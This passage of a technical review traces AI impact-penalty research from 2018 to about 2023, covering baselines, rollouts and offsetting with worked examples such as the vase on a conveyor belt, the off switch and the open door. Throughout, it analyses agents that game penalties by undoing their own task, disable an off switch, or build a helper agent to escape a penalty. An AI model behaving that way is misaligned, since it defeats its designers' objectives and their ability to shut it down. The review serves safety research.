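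The unclear result is for the undiscounted attainable utility penalty that counts only losses. Rescuing the vase does not reduce what the agent could achieve in the long run, so the agent should have nothing to offset and keep the vase safe. Its behaviour did not clearly show this, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to the agent's learned values not having converged. The result is therefore little evidence for or against that penalty.

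Undiscounted, loss-only penalties pass the Vase test, but they ignore reversible side effects such as the open drawer in the earlier example. Adding discounting to penalize those effects restores the incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

### A second implementation, and the limits of a small world

Turner and colleagues built their own version of the test in 2019 and called it Offset. The agent earns 1 point for stepping down twice and rescuing the vase, and loses 2 points from a hidden score if it then puts the vase back. Most of their agents chose actions by planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, rather than by learning through trial and error.

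The results matched. With the inaction baseline, both attainable utility and relative reachability led the agent to return the vase, even though relative reachability counted only losses and used a discount of 0.996. The agent left the vase alone under attainable utility with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline, and also when it had no penalty. A variant of attainable utility that counted only losses also passed, but it used the stepwise inaction baseline, so its success does not show that ignoring gains solves the problem.

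In Turner and colleagues' explanation of the failures, as in the arithmetic above, the agent returns the vase to avoid a continuing penalty. Q-learning agents and planners behave the same way, so the behaviour is unlikely to be a quirk of one training method.

These experiments establish that the incentive exists. There are at most 2,401 combinations of positions for the agent and the vase, so an agent can find a near-optimal policy. Its behaviour then shows which outcome scores best under the reward and penalty combined. A more capable agent with the same reward and penalty would have the same incentive.

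These experiments do not show how often offsetting would occur in practice. Krakovna and colleagues called their 2018 experiments a proof of concept and computed the penalties with full knowledge of the environment, including what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent in a larger world would have to estimate what would have happened, and its errors could hide the incentive to offset or create new incentives. It might also never discover a sequence of moves that returns the environment to the baseline.

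The Vase environment also contains nothing else the agent could damage. An agent without an impact penalty already behaves perfectly there, so adding one has no benefit. The test can therefore reveal a harmful incentive, but it cannot show whether a penalty's protection elsewhere would be worth the risk. Passing the test also does not mean that a penalty avoids harmful offsetting in general, as the starting-state baseline illustrates.

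### Why the starting-state baseline passes, and a parcel that it would send back

The starting-state baseline passes the Vase test because the vase starts out intact and the agent's task is to keep it that way, so success keeps the world close to the baseline. If the agent put the vase back and let it break, it could no longer reach any state with an intact vase, and its penalty under relative reachability would rise. The penalty discourages offsetting here for the same reason that it caused interference in the sushi restaurant. In the 2018 version of the two environments, the agent's task differed only in whether it received a reward for taking the object off the belt.

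Unreachability with the starting-state baseline also passes, but only because the penalty stays at its maximum whatever the agent does, as in the sushi restaurant.

A task that requires a change gives a different result. Suppose a robot earns a one-off reward of 50 for delivering a parcel from a depot to a customer's door, which takes 5 steps. The episode lasts 30 steps, nothing moves unless the robot moves it, and the deviation is 0.1 for every step that the parcel is away from the depot. With β = 10, the penalty is 1 point for each of those steps. If the robot leaves the parcel at the door, it earns 50 − 30 = 20 points. If it carries the parcel straight back, the parcel reaches the depot on step 10, after 9 penalized steps, and the robot earns 50 − 9 = 41.

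The starting-state and inaction baselines now both reward harmful offsetting, because the parcel started in the depot and would still be there if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna's slides associate the starting-state baseline with interference and the inaction baseline with offsetting, which fits the two conveyor-belt environments. In general, either baseline can produce offsetting when completing the task leaves things in a different state from the baseline. The starting-state baseline avoids offsetting only for tasks that preserve what was there at the start.

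The parcel example also shows a limit of undiscounted penalties on losses. Leaving the parcel at the customer's door incurs no such penalty as long as the robot could carry it back. Suppose, however, that the depot locks its doors at step 20. In the inaction baseline, the parcel is then inside the depot. If the real parcel is still at the customer's door, the robot can no longer return it, and undiscounted relative reachability over the two possible locations gives a deviation of 1/2 at every remaining step. The robot can avoid this by carrying the parcel back just before the doors lock. This problem doesn't arise with the vase, because the agent can return it to the belt for almost the whole episode, and at the end too few steps remain for the agent to gain anything by returning it.

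The stepwise inaction baseline passes the Vase test for another reason. After the rescue, the agent compares each new action only with doing nothing at that moment, so leaving the vase where it is incurs no penalty. This holds wherever the vase started and whether or not the agent can return it.

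## 2018 to 2019: comparing only with the last action

In 2018 Turner, later the first author of *Conservative Agency*, listed properties that an impact penalty should have. One was "no offsetting", which means that the penalty should not give the agent a reason to reduce its measured impact by making the world more like it was, or more like it would have been. Turner has since disowned the practice of grading penalties against such a list, but the no-offsetting requirement remained in use. He proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to meet it.

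### Offsetting afterwards and offsetting beforehand

Turner distinguished two kinds of offsetting by when the agent arranges it. Ex post offsetting comes after the effect, as when the agent puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

In ex ante offsetting, the agent arranges the offset before the effect occurs. In Turner's example, the agent has a device that rescues the vase and then returns it to the belt at the press of a button. The agent collects the reward and never has to do anything that looks like undoing its work.

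Ex post offsetting is easy to recognize, because a separate action reverses an earlier one. Ex ante offsetting is much harder to define. Some people had suggested to Turner that it should include a cancer cure that also kills the patients when they would have died anyway. He wasn't sure, because he doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an action's later effects. He also worried about forbidding too much. If an agent builds a self-driving car to take Bob to work, a rule that penalized every movement of the car separately might make the project impossible. But a penalty that allowed ex ante offsetting in general would have all the drawbacks of ex post offsetting, and the agent would only need to plan further ahead. Turner left the question open and called the boundary "seemingly value-laden", although his list also required a penalty to work without human values.

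### Why the agent has nothing left to undo

The stepwise inaction baseline deals with ex post offsetting. At every step the agent compares the current state with the state the world would be in if it had done nothing in place of its last action:

s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

The superscript gives the time at which the imagined inaction begins. In the inaction baseline, sₜ⁽⁰⁾, it begins at time 0, and the imagined world differs more from the real one as the agent works. Here it begins one step ago, so the imagined world includes the effects of everything the agent did before that.

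Suppose the agent has just rescued the vase and collected its one-off reward. If it now takes a noop, the real state matches the baseline and the deviation is zero. The deviation for any other action cannot be negative, so no later action can bring the total penalty below what the agent would incur by standing still. Since there is no more reward to earn, standing still is at least as good as any other plan. Turner proved a version of this in 2018 in one line, using the fact that adding non-negative numbers to a sum cannot make it smaller.

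As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the agent receives the penalty for a change once, at the same time as the reward for that change. From the next step on, the change is part of the baseline.

This baseline changes the totals in the previous section's vase example. The reward is again 50, β is 10 and the deviation is 0.1. The agent now loses 1 point for taking the vase off the belt, nothing for leaving it off, and 1 more for putting it back. It earns 49 if it leaves the vase off and 48 if it puts it back, compared with 31 and 48 under the inaction baseline.

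| What the agent does | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and leaves it off the belt | 49.9 | 49 | 20 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 49.8 | 48 | −10 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At any weight β, keeping the vase safe scores 0.1β higher than returning it. It also scores higher than doing nothing as long as β is below 500. The designer can therefore go back to using the weight to balance the task against side effects.

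The sum leaves out the several moves the agent takes to walk around the vase. With a discounted measure, each of these moves slightly changes how quickly the agent can reach other places, so each would add a small penalty and make returning the vase even less attractive.

### Falling vases and inaction rollouts

A comparison that covers one step can miss harm that takes several. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is still intact in the air. In later steps, the vase is already falling when the baseline starts, so it hits the ground and breaks at the same moment in the baseline too. If the deviation measure depends only on whether the vase is intact, the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

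A reachability measure would detect some of this early, since the agent cannot restore a vase that is already out of its grasp. It does worse when the agent could still step in. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, it could take the vase off at the next step, so every state with an intact vase remains reachable and the deviation is close to zero. The agent can then stand by without penalty while the vase breaks. This doesn't restore the incentive to put a rescued vase back, but the penalty hardly discourages the agent from doing so.

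Turner and colleagues use an off switch to show how large the error can be. The agent will be shut down permanently unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only other reward function in the measure gives 1 point for every step the agent is on. Disabling the switch at the first step produces a penalty of 1 if the agent compares it with a single noop, because it could still disable the switch after that noop. If the agent compares disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Their experiments use a γ of 0.996, which makes this penalty 250.

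The fix is to look ahead with inaction rollouts. The agent predicts two sequences of states, one from the current state and one from the baseline state, assuming in both that it does nothing from then on. If its last action has a delayed effect, the two sequences will diverge even if the starting states look alike.

Turner and colleagues compare the sequences at a single later time step. This is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. The 2019 paper by Krakovna and colleagues uses the whole of both sequences instead, giving later states less weight. For any source of value x, which may be a state to reach or another reward function, they define the rollout value of a state s̃ₜ as

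RVₓ(s̃ₜ) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Vₓ(s̃ₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵗ⁾)

Here k counts the steps from 0 upwards, s̃ₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the state after k noops, and Vₓ is the value of that state according to x. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. The deviation is then the weighted sum, over all x, of

f(RVₓ(s′ₜ) − RVₓ(sₜ))

where f either counts only losses or takes the absolute difference, as before.

In a deterministic world, the agent can compute a state's rollout value from that of the next state instead of summing an infinite series. If I(s) is the state that follows s after one noop, then RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ)Vₓ(s) + γRVₓ(I(s)).

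Suppose one source of value is a vase, worth 1 while whole and 0 once broken, and let γ be 0.9. The agent puts a safe vase on the belt, where it will break two steps later. The values along the rollout from the current state are 1, 1, 0, 0, …, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. In the baseline the vase stays safe, so the rollout value is 1. The agent incurs the deviation of 0.81 when it puts the vase down. Without rollouts, the deviation would have been 1 − 1 = 0. If the agent does nothing at the next step, the two rollouts are identical and there is no further penalty.

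The same figures apply to the rescue. If the agent takes a vase off the belt two steps before it would break, the rollout value is 1 in reality and 0.19 in the baseline. This gain of 0.81 adds to the deviation unless f ignores gains. Putting the vase back in the same position adds 0.81 either way. If f ignores gains, the total deviation is therefore 0 for an agent that keeps the vase safe and 0.81 for one that returns it. If f counts gains, the totals are 0.81 and 1.62. Counting gains increases the penalty for the rescue, but it can no longer make returning the vase worthwhile.

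### The device that returns the vase

Rollouts are less effective against ex ante offsetting, as Turner's button shows. Suppose pressing it makes the device lift the vase off the belt, hold it for a while and put it back, so that the vase breaks six steps after the press instead of two. The rollout value is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47, compared with 0.19 in the baseline. If gains count, the deviation is about 0.28, while a permanent rescue has a deviation of 0.81. The agent receives the same one-off reward for both, so it does better by using the device, which causes the smaller deviation.

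The device could do even better if the comparison were made at a single later time step. If the vase has broken in both sequences by then, the deviation is zero. A measure that counts only losses gives the agent no reason to prefer or avoid the device, since both rescues have a deviation of zero.

The proof that an agent never gains from ex post offsetting still holds here, but it covers only what the agent does after a change, and the device is part of the action that makes the change. Looking ahead lets the agent recognize delayed harm, but also that a delayed reversal will reduce its penalty.

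Turner's 2018 proposal added a rule for this, which he called intent verification. Any action that did not improve the agent's prospects of achieving its task compared with doing nothing would incur a penalty of 1.01. The task could be worth at most 1, so the agent would never take such an action. Building the part of the device that returns the vase does not help with the rescue, so the rule would forbid it.

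This works best if actions are small. Pressing the button on a finished device is a single action that helps with the task, so it would pass. Turner recognized that large actions could hide an offset and suggested a stricter version, in which the agent may take only the actions it would choose without an impact penalty, or ones close to them. But if the reward is one-off, the device and a rescue by hand may be equally good ways of doing the task, and even the stricter rule would not choose between them. He trusted the idea more than his arguments for it seem to justify.

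### Tests in five grid worlds

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested the stepwise inaction baseline against its rivals. Their agents received the reward

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ is the noop, λ is their name for the penalty weight, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th other reward function after taking action a in state s. A noop incurs no penalty, because the two terms inside the bars are then equal. This holds even in a world with chance events, since Qᵢ is an expected value.

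Dividing the penalty by the total that the agent could attain after a noop gives λ a similar meaning in every environment. An agent that ends the episode by reaching its goal can attain nothing afterwards, so the fraction is 1. The goal gives a reward of 1 point, so reaching it is worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. In the trials, agents with λ above 1 never finished the task.

They drew 30 other reward functions at random for each trial and set γ to 0.996. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. Each of the five worlds tested for one kind of bad behaviour:

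- **Options:** the agent can push a crate into a corner, as in the Box environment.
- **Damage:** the agent can bump into a person who is pacing up and down.
- **Correction:** the agent can disable its off switch.
- **Offset:** the agent can put a rescued vase back on the belt.
- **Interference:** the agent can stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

Turner and colleagues scored all five worlds the same way as Offset, with 1 point for the task and a hidden loss of 2 for the bad behaviour.

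| Penalty | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction baseline, with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, learned without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The same, with rollouts, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
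| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The clearest evidence about offsetting comes from comparing the full version of attainable utility with the version that used the inaction baseline. Both agents planned nine steps ahead with the same weight, discount factor and learned values for the other reward functions, so they differed only in their baseline. Their results differed only in Offset, which the inaction-baseline version failed. Relative reachability also failed Offset, but it used a different deviation measure and weight (0.2 instead of 0.67) as well as a different baseline, so its failure alone would not show that the baseline was the cause.

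The agent without rollouts compared each action with a single noop. It learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, taking random actions in the first 4,000. It passed Offset but failed Correction. A one-step comparison was therefore enough to remove the incentive for ex post offsetting, but the agent needed rollouts to account for delayed effects, in this case being shut down. Without rollouts, it left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that weight it didn't do the task.

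Rollouts did not help the agent that counted only losses, because it loses nothing by staying switched on. So the only penalty to pass all five tests combined the stepwise inaction baseline, rollouts and a penalty on gains. According to the arithmetic above, this combination would reward the agent for using the device that returns the vase. None of the five worlds contains such a device, so the passes in Offset are evidence only about ex post offsetting.

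### How the two sets of experiments compare

The results in Offset agree with the revised paper by Krakovna and colleagues, in which every penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline passed the Vase test. This agreement is stronger evidence because the methods differed. Krakovna and colleagues summed over whole rollouts, while Turner and colleagues compared a single later state. Krakovna and colleagues also tuned β separately in each environment to get the best hidden score. A pass in their tests therefore shows that a suitable weight exists, but a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score and may not find it easily. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 for attainable utility in all five worlds, which is a harder test.

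Turner and colleagues also predicted that relative reachability would pass all five of their tests if it had a stepwise inaction baseline and counted gains as well as losses. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues partly support this. With that combination, the agent left the sushi on the belt, kept the vase safe and pushed the box the right way. The experiments had no stepwise result for the off switch, because their way of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment and the off-switch environment isn't deterministic.

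Outside a grid world, an agent would have to estimate what would happen if it did nothing. This is somewhat easier with the stepwise inaction baseline than with the inaction baseline, because the agent can start from its present situation instead of keeping track of a world in which it never acted.

### The preferred baseline by 2020

By 2020, researchers working on impact penalties generally considered the stepwise inaction baseline the best available. In the grid worlds, it avoided both the interference caused by the starting-state baseline and the offsetting caused by the inaction baseline. Undiscounted, loss-only relative reachability with the inaction baseline had also avoided both, but Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes too needed the stepwise inaction baseline.

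Turner and colleagues also compared the assumptions behind each baseline. A designer who chooses the starting state assumes that people had already arranged the world as they want it when the agent began. A designer who chooses the inaction baseline assumes that the world will become well arranged if the agent does nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the agent's actions. If someone moves their desk because the agent has cleared a corner of the room, the next baseline includes the desk's new position, so the agent has no reason to move it back.

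Even supporters of this baseline knew that doing nothing can be a poor default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing (a noop) at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it incurs no penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled the coffee anyway. They suggest a different default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one without reference to the task.

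Rollouts add another difficulty in the driving example. According to a comment in the online discussion *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the agent can incur a penalty every time it turns the wheel, since each turn prevents the crash that would follow from doing nothing. After ten bends it may have incurred ten penalties for staying on one road. The commenter adds that the agent could benefit from building a second agent to steer. Doing nothing would then no longer lead to a crash, and the first agent would in effect have replaced the stepwise inaction baseline with an ordinary inaction baseline. This is another way to reduce later penalties in advance. The commenter argues that rollouts would at least make the first agent accountable for whatever the second one does, but someone replying doubts that they solve the problem.

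In an October 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reversed their position and recommended measuring from the start of the episode again, because an agent that compares only with its last action has no reason to undo the side effects of earlier ones. Later papers still use comparisons with the last action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline because it avoids penalizing one action several times and gives inaction no penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' comparison between an action and a baseline action, and adds a method for adjusting the weight while the system runs.

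## 2018 to 2020: when undoing an effect is what the designer wants

The stepwise inaction baseline removes an agent's incentive to undo its earlier effects, even when the designer wants them undone. A designer would not want the agent to undo its rescue of a vase, but would want it to clean up paint it spilled or close a door it opened. A commenter on Turner's 2018 list of properties raised this objection to its "no offsetting" requirement.

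### The diamond mines

In the commenter's first example, an agent turns the world into diamond mines, notices that no humans are left and decides to put them back. In the second, a system has to cool a data centre. Its plan would double the concentration of nitrogen in the atmosphere, but the system could cheaply build machines that would bring the nitrogen back to normal without any other drastic effects. The commenter thought a designer would want the agent to restore the world in both cases.

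Turner answered that a designer would prefer that the agent never turn the world into diamond mines. He wanted to measure impact throughout the agent's course of action, because an agent judged only on the end state could do almost anything as long as it cleaned up afterwards. He found the nitrogen plan more reasonable, provided nothing went wrong with the machines.

The commenter agreed that an agent should not mine the whole Earth without consulting people in detail. But the commenter argued that if an agent has already done it, the low-impact course is to clean up, so a measure that discourages the clean-up is flawed. Turner replied that a low-impact agent would dig a few diamond mines without much fuss and leave no mess.

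Turner was considering the moment when an agent chooses a plan, while the commenter was considering the moment after an agent has carried out a bad one. An impact penalty applies at every step, so it has to work at both moments.

The commenter's nitrogen example is better than the diamond mine one, because restoring the old nitrogen concentration undoes the change. In the diamond mine example, the agent would replace the people who died with different people, so restoring the total would not undo any deaths. The death rate in the cancer example has the same problem.

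Turner also asked how a measure that favours offsetting could decide what to offset without judging what people value. Another reply in the discussion gave the example that people would want an AI to reverse the rise in nitrogen, but not the changes in their brains that came from learning that the AI exists. Both are departures from a world without the AI, so a designer who wants only the first reversed has to build a value judgment into the measure. Yudkowsky had met the same value-laden boundary with the cancer cure.

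The argument shows that a value-free measure cannot single out the nitrogen as an effect to undo. A measure that never encourages offsetting doesn't solve the problem, because it treats the nitrogen and the memories alike and so doesn't encourage the agent to undo the change in nitrogen. The commenter instead proposed comparing the world with normal conditions, such as the usual number of humans and amount of nitrogen. This describes the result a designer wants, but not how an agent would learn which conditions matter. Later in the discussion, the commenter grew more doubtful that any sensible impact measure was possible.

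### Unfinished plans and mistakes

The commenter also objected that Turner's penalty differs greatly depending on whether an agent builds a nuclear reactor before or after its safety features, although the finished reactor is the same.

Turner defended the difference because people may want to switch an agent off halfway through a task, and a plan that relies on later clean-up is dangerous if the agent stops before the clean-up. He compared this to juggling bombs, asking whether that should count as low impact just because the juggler is good at it.

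Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of scenarios for checking impact penalties, includes one in which a system has nearly finished a nuclear power plant. The plant will soon start running and will release dangerous radiation unless the system adds safety features. Filan, then a graduate student, credited the scenario to a fellow student, Adam Gleave. The danger is a good reason to build the safety features first, but they are still needed once the reactor exists. Filan wants the system to add them, and notes that penalties with a stepwise inaction baseline have trouble here.

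Some tasks may have no safe order of steps. The commenter imagined people who want to create an intelligent species that lives on only one planet. The species would spread to many others unless a stern talk persuaded it to stay, and nobody can give that talk before the species exists. Turner suggested designing a species that doesn't spread. The commenter replied that this might be impossible, and that a penalty should still work in that case.

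Doing nothing while driving is dangerous at almost any moment, so Turner suggested that the agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. The penalty would then compare the whole safe journey with no journey. But the commenter pointed out that the car might be harder to interrupt than the original agent. The workaround therefore gives up some of the safety that Turner used to justify his rule.

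Turner's position is weakest when the harm comes from a mistake. Suppose an agent takes an action that it predicts to be harmless, and one step later it learns that the action will poison a well. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for the well when it acts, because it doesn't foresee the poisoning. Letting the poisoning happen incurs no penalty either, because by then the well will be poisoned if the agent does nothing. If the deviation measure counts gains, the agent incurs a penalty for saving the well. Under the inaction baseline, the water is clean in the reference state, so the agent would incur a penalty at every step after the poison arrived and has a reason to stop it.

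Turner answered that people could switch the agent off and do the clean-up themselves. He also thought designers should keep less capable agents away from situations where they could do great damage, and that an agent able to plan something drastic would understand the world well enough to foresee the consequences. His answer covers deliberate plans better than accidents. People can take over only if they notice the problem in time and can fix it, and Turner left open how a penalty should work when the model of the world is inaccurate.

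### The open door

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues explain their return to the inaction baseline with the example of an agent that has to go from a house to a store. The agent must open the door to leave, and the wind will then knock over a vase inside the house unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent can reach the store either way, and the episode ends there.

When the agent opens the door, it compares this with staying inside behind a closed door. In an inaction rollout from the open door, the wind breaks the vase, so the agent incurs a penalty for the vase immediately. At the next step, the agent is outside, the door is open and the vase is still intact. Doing nothing now leads to a broken vase, so the agent incurs no further penalty for leaving the door open, and closing it does not cancel the earlier penalty.

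The paper concludes that the agent has no incentive to close the door. In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna made the stronger claim that the stepwise baseline would penalize closing it. The deviation measure determines which claim is right.

We can check this with relative reachability, counting only the door and the vase, not the agent's position. The door can be open or closed and the vase intact or broken, which gives four possible states. Suppose the agent can open or close the door in one step, the wind breaks the vase if the door stays open for one more step, and all discount factors are 0.99.

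After closing the door, the agent needs two steps to reach the state with an open door and a broken vase, and three to reach the one with a closed door and a broken vase. From the baseline, where the door is open and the vase already broken, these states are zero steps and one step away. The average loss over the four states is

[(1 − 0.99²) + (0.99 − 0.99³)] / 4 ≈ 0.01

The agent has also kept the two states with an intact vase within reach, and neither is reachable from the baseline. This gain adds (1 + 0.99)/4, or about 0.50, if the measure counts gains. With β = 10, the total penalties for the trip are:

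| What the agent does | Losses only | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Opens the door and closes it | 5.0 | 10.1 |

In both columns, the agent does better by leaving the door open. If the measure counts gains, closing the door doubles the penalty, because the agent is penalized once for endangering the vase and again for saving it. Closing the door adds no penalty only if the measure is undiscounted and ignores gains, and even then the agent has no reason to close it.

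With the inaction baseline, the reference state has a closed door and an intact vase throughout. If the agent leaves the door open, it receives a penalty of about 5 points at each remaining step after the vase breaks. If it closes the door, the door and the vase match the baseline and this penalty disappears. The example shows an advantage of the inaction baseline but can't show its known weakness, because the episode ends at the store and the agent has no chance to undo the errand itself, for instance by going home without the shopping.

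### The car at the red light

In Krakovna's other example from 2020, a car has to drive along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward on reaching B. Once it has accelerated, it keeps moving at the same speed unless it brakes, so a noop carries it forward. On the way there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing the road.

The table shows what happens to the pedestrian under the stepwise inaction baseline with inaction rollouts. The third column gives the predicted outcome if the car takes the action and then does nothing, and the fourth gives the outcome if it does nothing from the start of that step.

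| State | Action | After the action | In the baseline | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked at A | Accelerate | Pedestrian hit | Pedestrian safe | Loss |
| Moving towards the light | Drive on | Pedestrian hit | Pedestrian hit | None |
| Moving towards the light | Brake | Pedestrian safe | Pedestrian hit | Gain |
| Stopped, pedestrian has crossed | Accelerate | Pedestrian safe | Pedestrian safe | None |

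The car incurs the penalty for the pedestrian when it leaves A, whether or not it later stops at the light. Suppose that reaching B earns 50 points, that each counted change in the pedestrian's fate adds 1 to the deviation, and that the delay from stopping loses the car 1 point. Driving through the red light then earns 50 − β. Stopping earns 49 − β if only losses count, and 49 − 2β if gains count too. Staying parked earns 0.

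Driving on therefore beats braking at every β. The car stays parked if the weight is above 50 and runs the red light if it is lower, so no weight makes it complete the trip and stop for the pedestrian. The penalty comes too early to affect whether the car brakes, just as the reward in the Vase environment came too early to affect whether the agent put the vase back.

With the inaction baseline, the car always compares the world with one in which it is still parked at A and the pedestrian is unharmed. If 10 steps remain after the collision, driving on earns 50 − 10β and braking earns 49, so the car brakes at any β above 0.1.

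Braking partly undoes the acceleration, and the car then accelerates again to finish the trip. Krakovna uses this to show that an agent may need to offset its own actions to complete a task safely. The example also supports Lindner and colleagues' more general warning that neither inaction baseline always represents a safe policy.

The sums above count only the pedestrian. If the car's position counted as well and the episode continued after B, the inaction baseline would also give the car a reason to drive back to A once it had collected a one-off reward.

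### The trade-off between delayed effects and offsetting

Krakovna described this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. To give an agent a reason to stop a delayed effect it has set in motion, the baseline has to leave out the action that caused the effect. But the baseline has to include that same action if the agent is to have no reason to undo it, so no baseline can do both.

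She noted that the starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off but causes interference. The parcel example showed that it avoids the trade-off only when the task preserves what was there at the start.

As a compromise, the review *Low impact agency* (2023) considers an inaction baseline that leaves out the agent's actions only for a window of fixed length. The agent can still gain by offsetting within the window, and it is not penalized for effects that appear after the window ends. The review suggests that this may be acceptable, because people want an agent to undo temporary changes it had to make along the way, and unwanted offsetting over a short period may not do much harm.

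How long an agent needs to undo something has no fixed connection with whether people want it undone. A window of three steps would give the right answer in both of the main examples, but only because of their layouts. The agent can close the door one step after opening it, whereas it needs five moves to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The same window would give the wrong answer for the vase if the agent could return it in one move, and for the door if the agent could close it only after a long walk around the house. Similarly, the safety features of a power plant might take months to build.

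### Telling clean-up from harmful offsetting

Krakovna's own criterion is whether the effect is part of the task. Undoing a task effect is harmful offsetting, and undoing a side effect is clean-up. The agent opens the door only to get out of the house, so the wind and any strangers who come in are side effects, and closing the door is clean-up. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt is harmful offsetting, because saving it was the task.

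A baseline cannot be used to apply this criterion, because it contains no information about the task. Suppose one agent opens the door to go shopping and another opens the same door to air the house. The world states, the baseline and the deviation measure are the same for both, so closing the door changes the penalty by the same amount. Yet closing it is clean-up for the first agent and harmful offsetting for the second. Any penalty that depends only on these three things must therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

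Filan's collection contains a similar pair of examples, the power plant and a version of Yudkowsky's pink car in which the agent can trick the owner into not noticing the paint. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to add the power plant's safety features, as Filan wants, but also to trick the car's owner. The stepwise inaction baseline discourages the trick but gives the agent no reason to add the safety features.

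A better deviation measure would not solve this. One commenter on Krakovna's analysis thought the red-light example showed that an agent has to know what the things around it mean to people, since killing a pedestrian is terrible and startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo both effects, and that the deviation measure should penalize the pedestrian's death more because it removes more options. Such a measure captures how large an effect is, but not whether people want it. Saving a vase from the belt and saving it from the wind can be equally large effects. Krakovna also accepted that impact measures probably need some knowledge of what things mean to people, though she hoped agents could learn much of it by observing the world.

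Her main proposal was to use the task reward, rather than the baseline, to keep the agent from undoing the task's effects. Someone must then specify what the task includes, which people themselves would find hard in some cases.

An effect can be both wanted and unwanted. Suppose a child goes through the open door to play in the garden while the agent is on its way out. The open door is a side effect of the shopping trip, but the child now needs it to get back in. Closing it would protect the vase but shut the child out. The inaction baseline makes this worse. If the child couldn't have opened the door alone, the child is still indoors in the reference state, so the agent may have a reason to bring the child back in and end the game.

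The same difficulty arises with much larger tasks. In the AXRP interview, Filan mentioned a cure for cancer and the invention of the internet, which people value mostly for what they make possible. He doubted that a designer could write all these good consequences into a reward function, and worried that an agent might deliver something that technically met the request but that nobody could use. Krakovna agreed that these later benefits are hard to specify and to separate from side effects. Longer lives follow from a cancer cure much as pollution follows from a power plant, but people want to keep the longer lives and clean up the pollution. She thought that telling such effects apart might require information about human preferences.

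Undoing an effect can cause new harm. An agent that has spilled paint might strip the varnish off the floor while scrubbing it. The inaction baseline partly accounts for this, because the damaged varnish is also a deviation. Suppose the paint adds 0.2 to the deviation at each step. Scrubbing has a 90% chance of restoring the floor completely and a 10% chance of ruining it, which would add 1. The expected deviation after scrubbing is 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so the agent scrubs. The floor's owner might have preferred to keep the paint, or at least to be asked. Turner had a similar doubt about the nitrogen machines, because a machine powerful enough to restore the atmosphere could do serious damage if it failed.

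An inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo old changes that people have come to rely on. Suppose a gardening robot cuts a gap in a hedge to bring in materials and cannot replant it until spring. By then the neighbours use the gap as a short cut to the bus stop. The baseline compares the current state with one in which the robot did nothing and the hedge is still whole, so the robot is penalized at every step while the gap remains. The neighbours' new route may add to the penalty, because they would not walk there if the hedge were whole. The robot therefore has a reason to close the gap.

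Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot leaves the gap alone, which is now what the neighbours want. But it would also have left the gap alone on the first day, when everyone wanted the hedge repaired. The inaction baseline also depends on an arbitrary date. If the owner restarts the robot in spring and the baseline resets to that date, the gap becomes part of the reference state and the robot no longer has a reason to close it, although nothing has changed for the hedge or the neighbours.

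## 2020 to 2023: rewarding the finished task, resetting the baseline and judging the end state

Clean-up and harmful offsetting can change the world in the same way, so an agent needs information about its task to tell them apart. Between 2020 and 2023, most researchers looked for that information in the task reward. Others changed the timing of the impact penalty, or used cause and effect to try to work out which changes were part of the task.

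### A reward for every step the task stays done

Krakovna's main proposal in 2020 was to change the task reward. It kept the inaction baseline because that baseline gives the agent a reason to clean up. In the Vase environment, the agent would receive a state-based reward, such as 1 point for every step the vase is off the belt, instead of a one-time 50 points for the rescue.

We can redo the earlier vase calculation with this reward. As before, the agent does not discount later rewards, moves freely and rescues the vase on step 2 of 20. The deviation δ is the same on every step the vase is off the belt, so each of those steps earns 1 − βδ. With δ = 0.1, the totals are:

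| What the agent does | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and leaves it off the belt | 17.1 | 9.5 | −19 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back after 2 steps | 1.8 | 1 | −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

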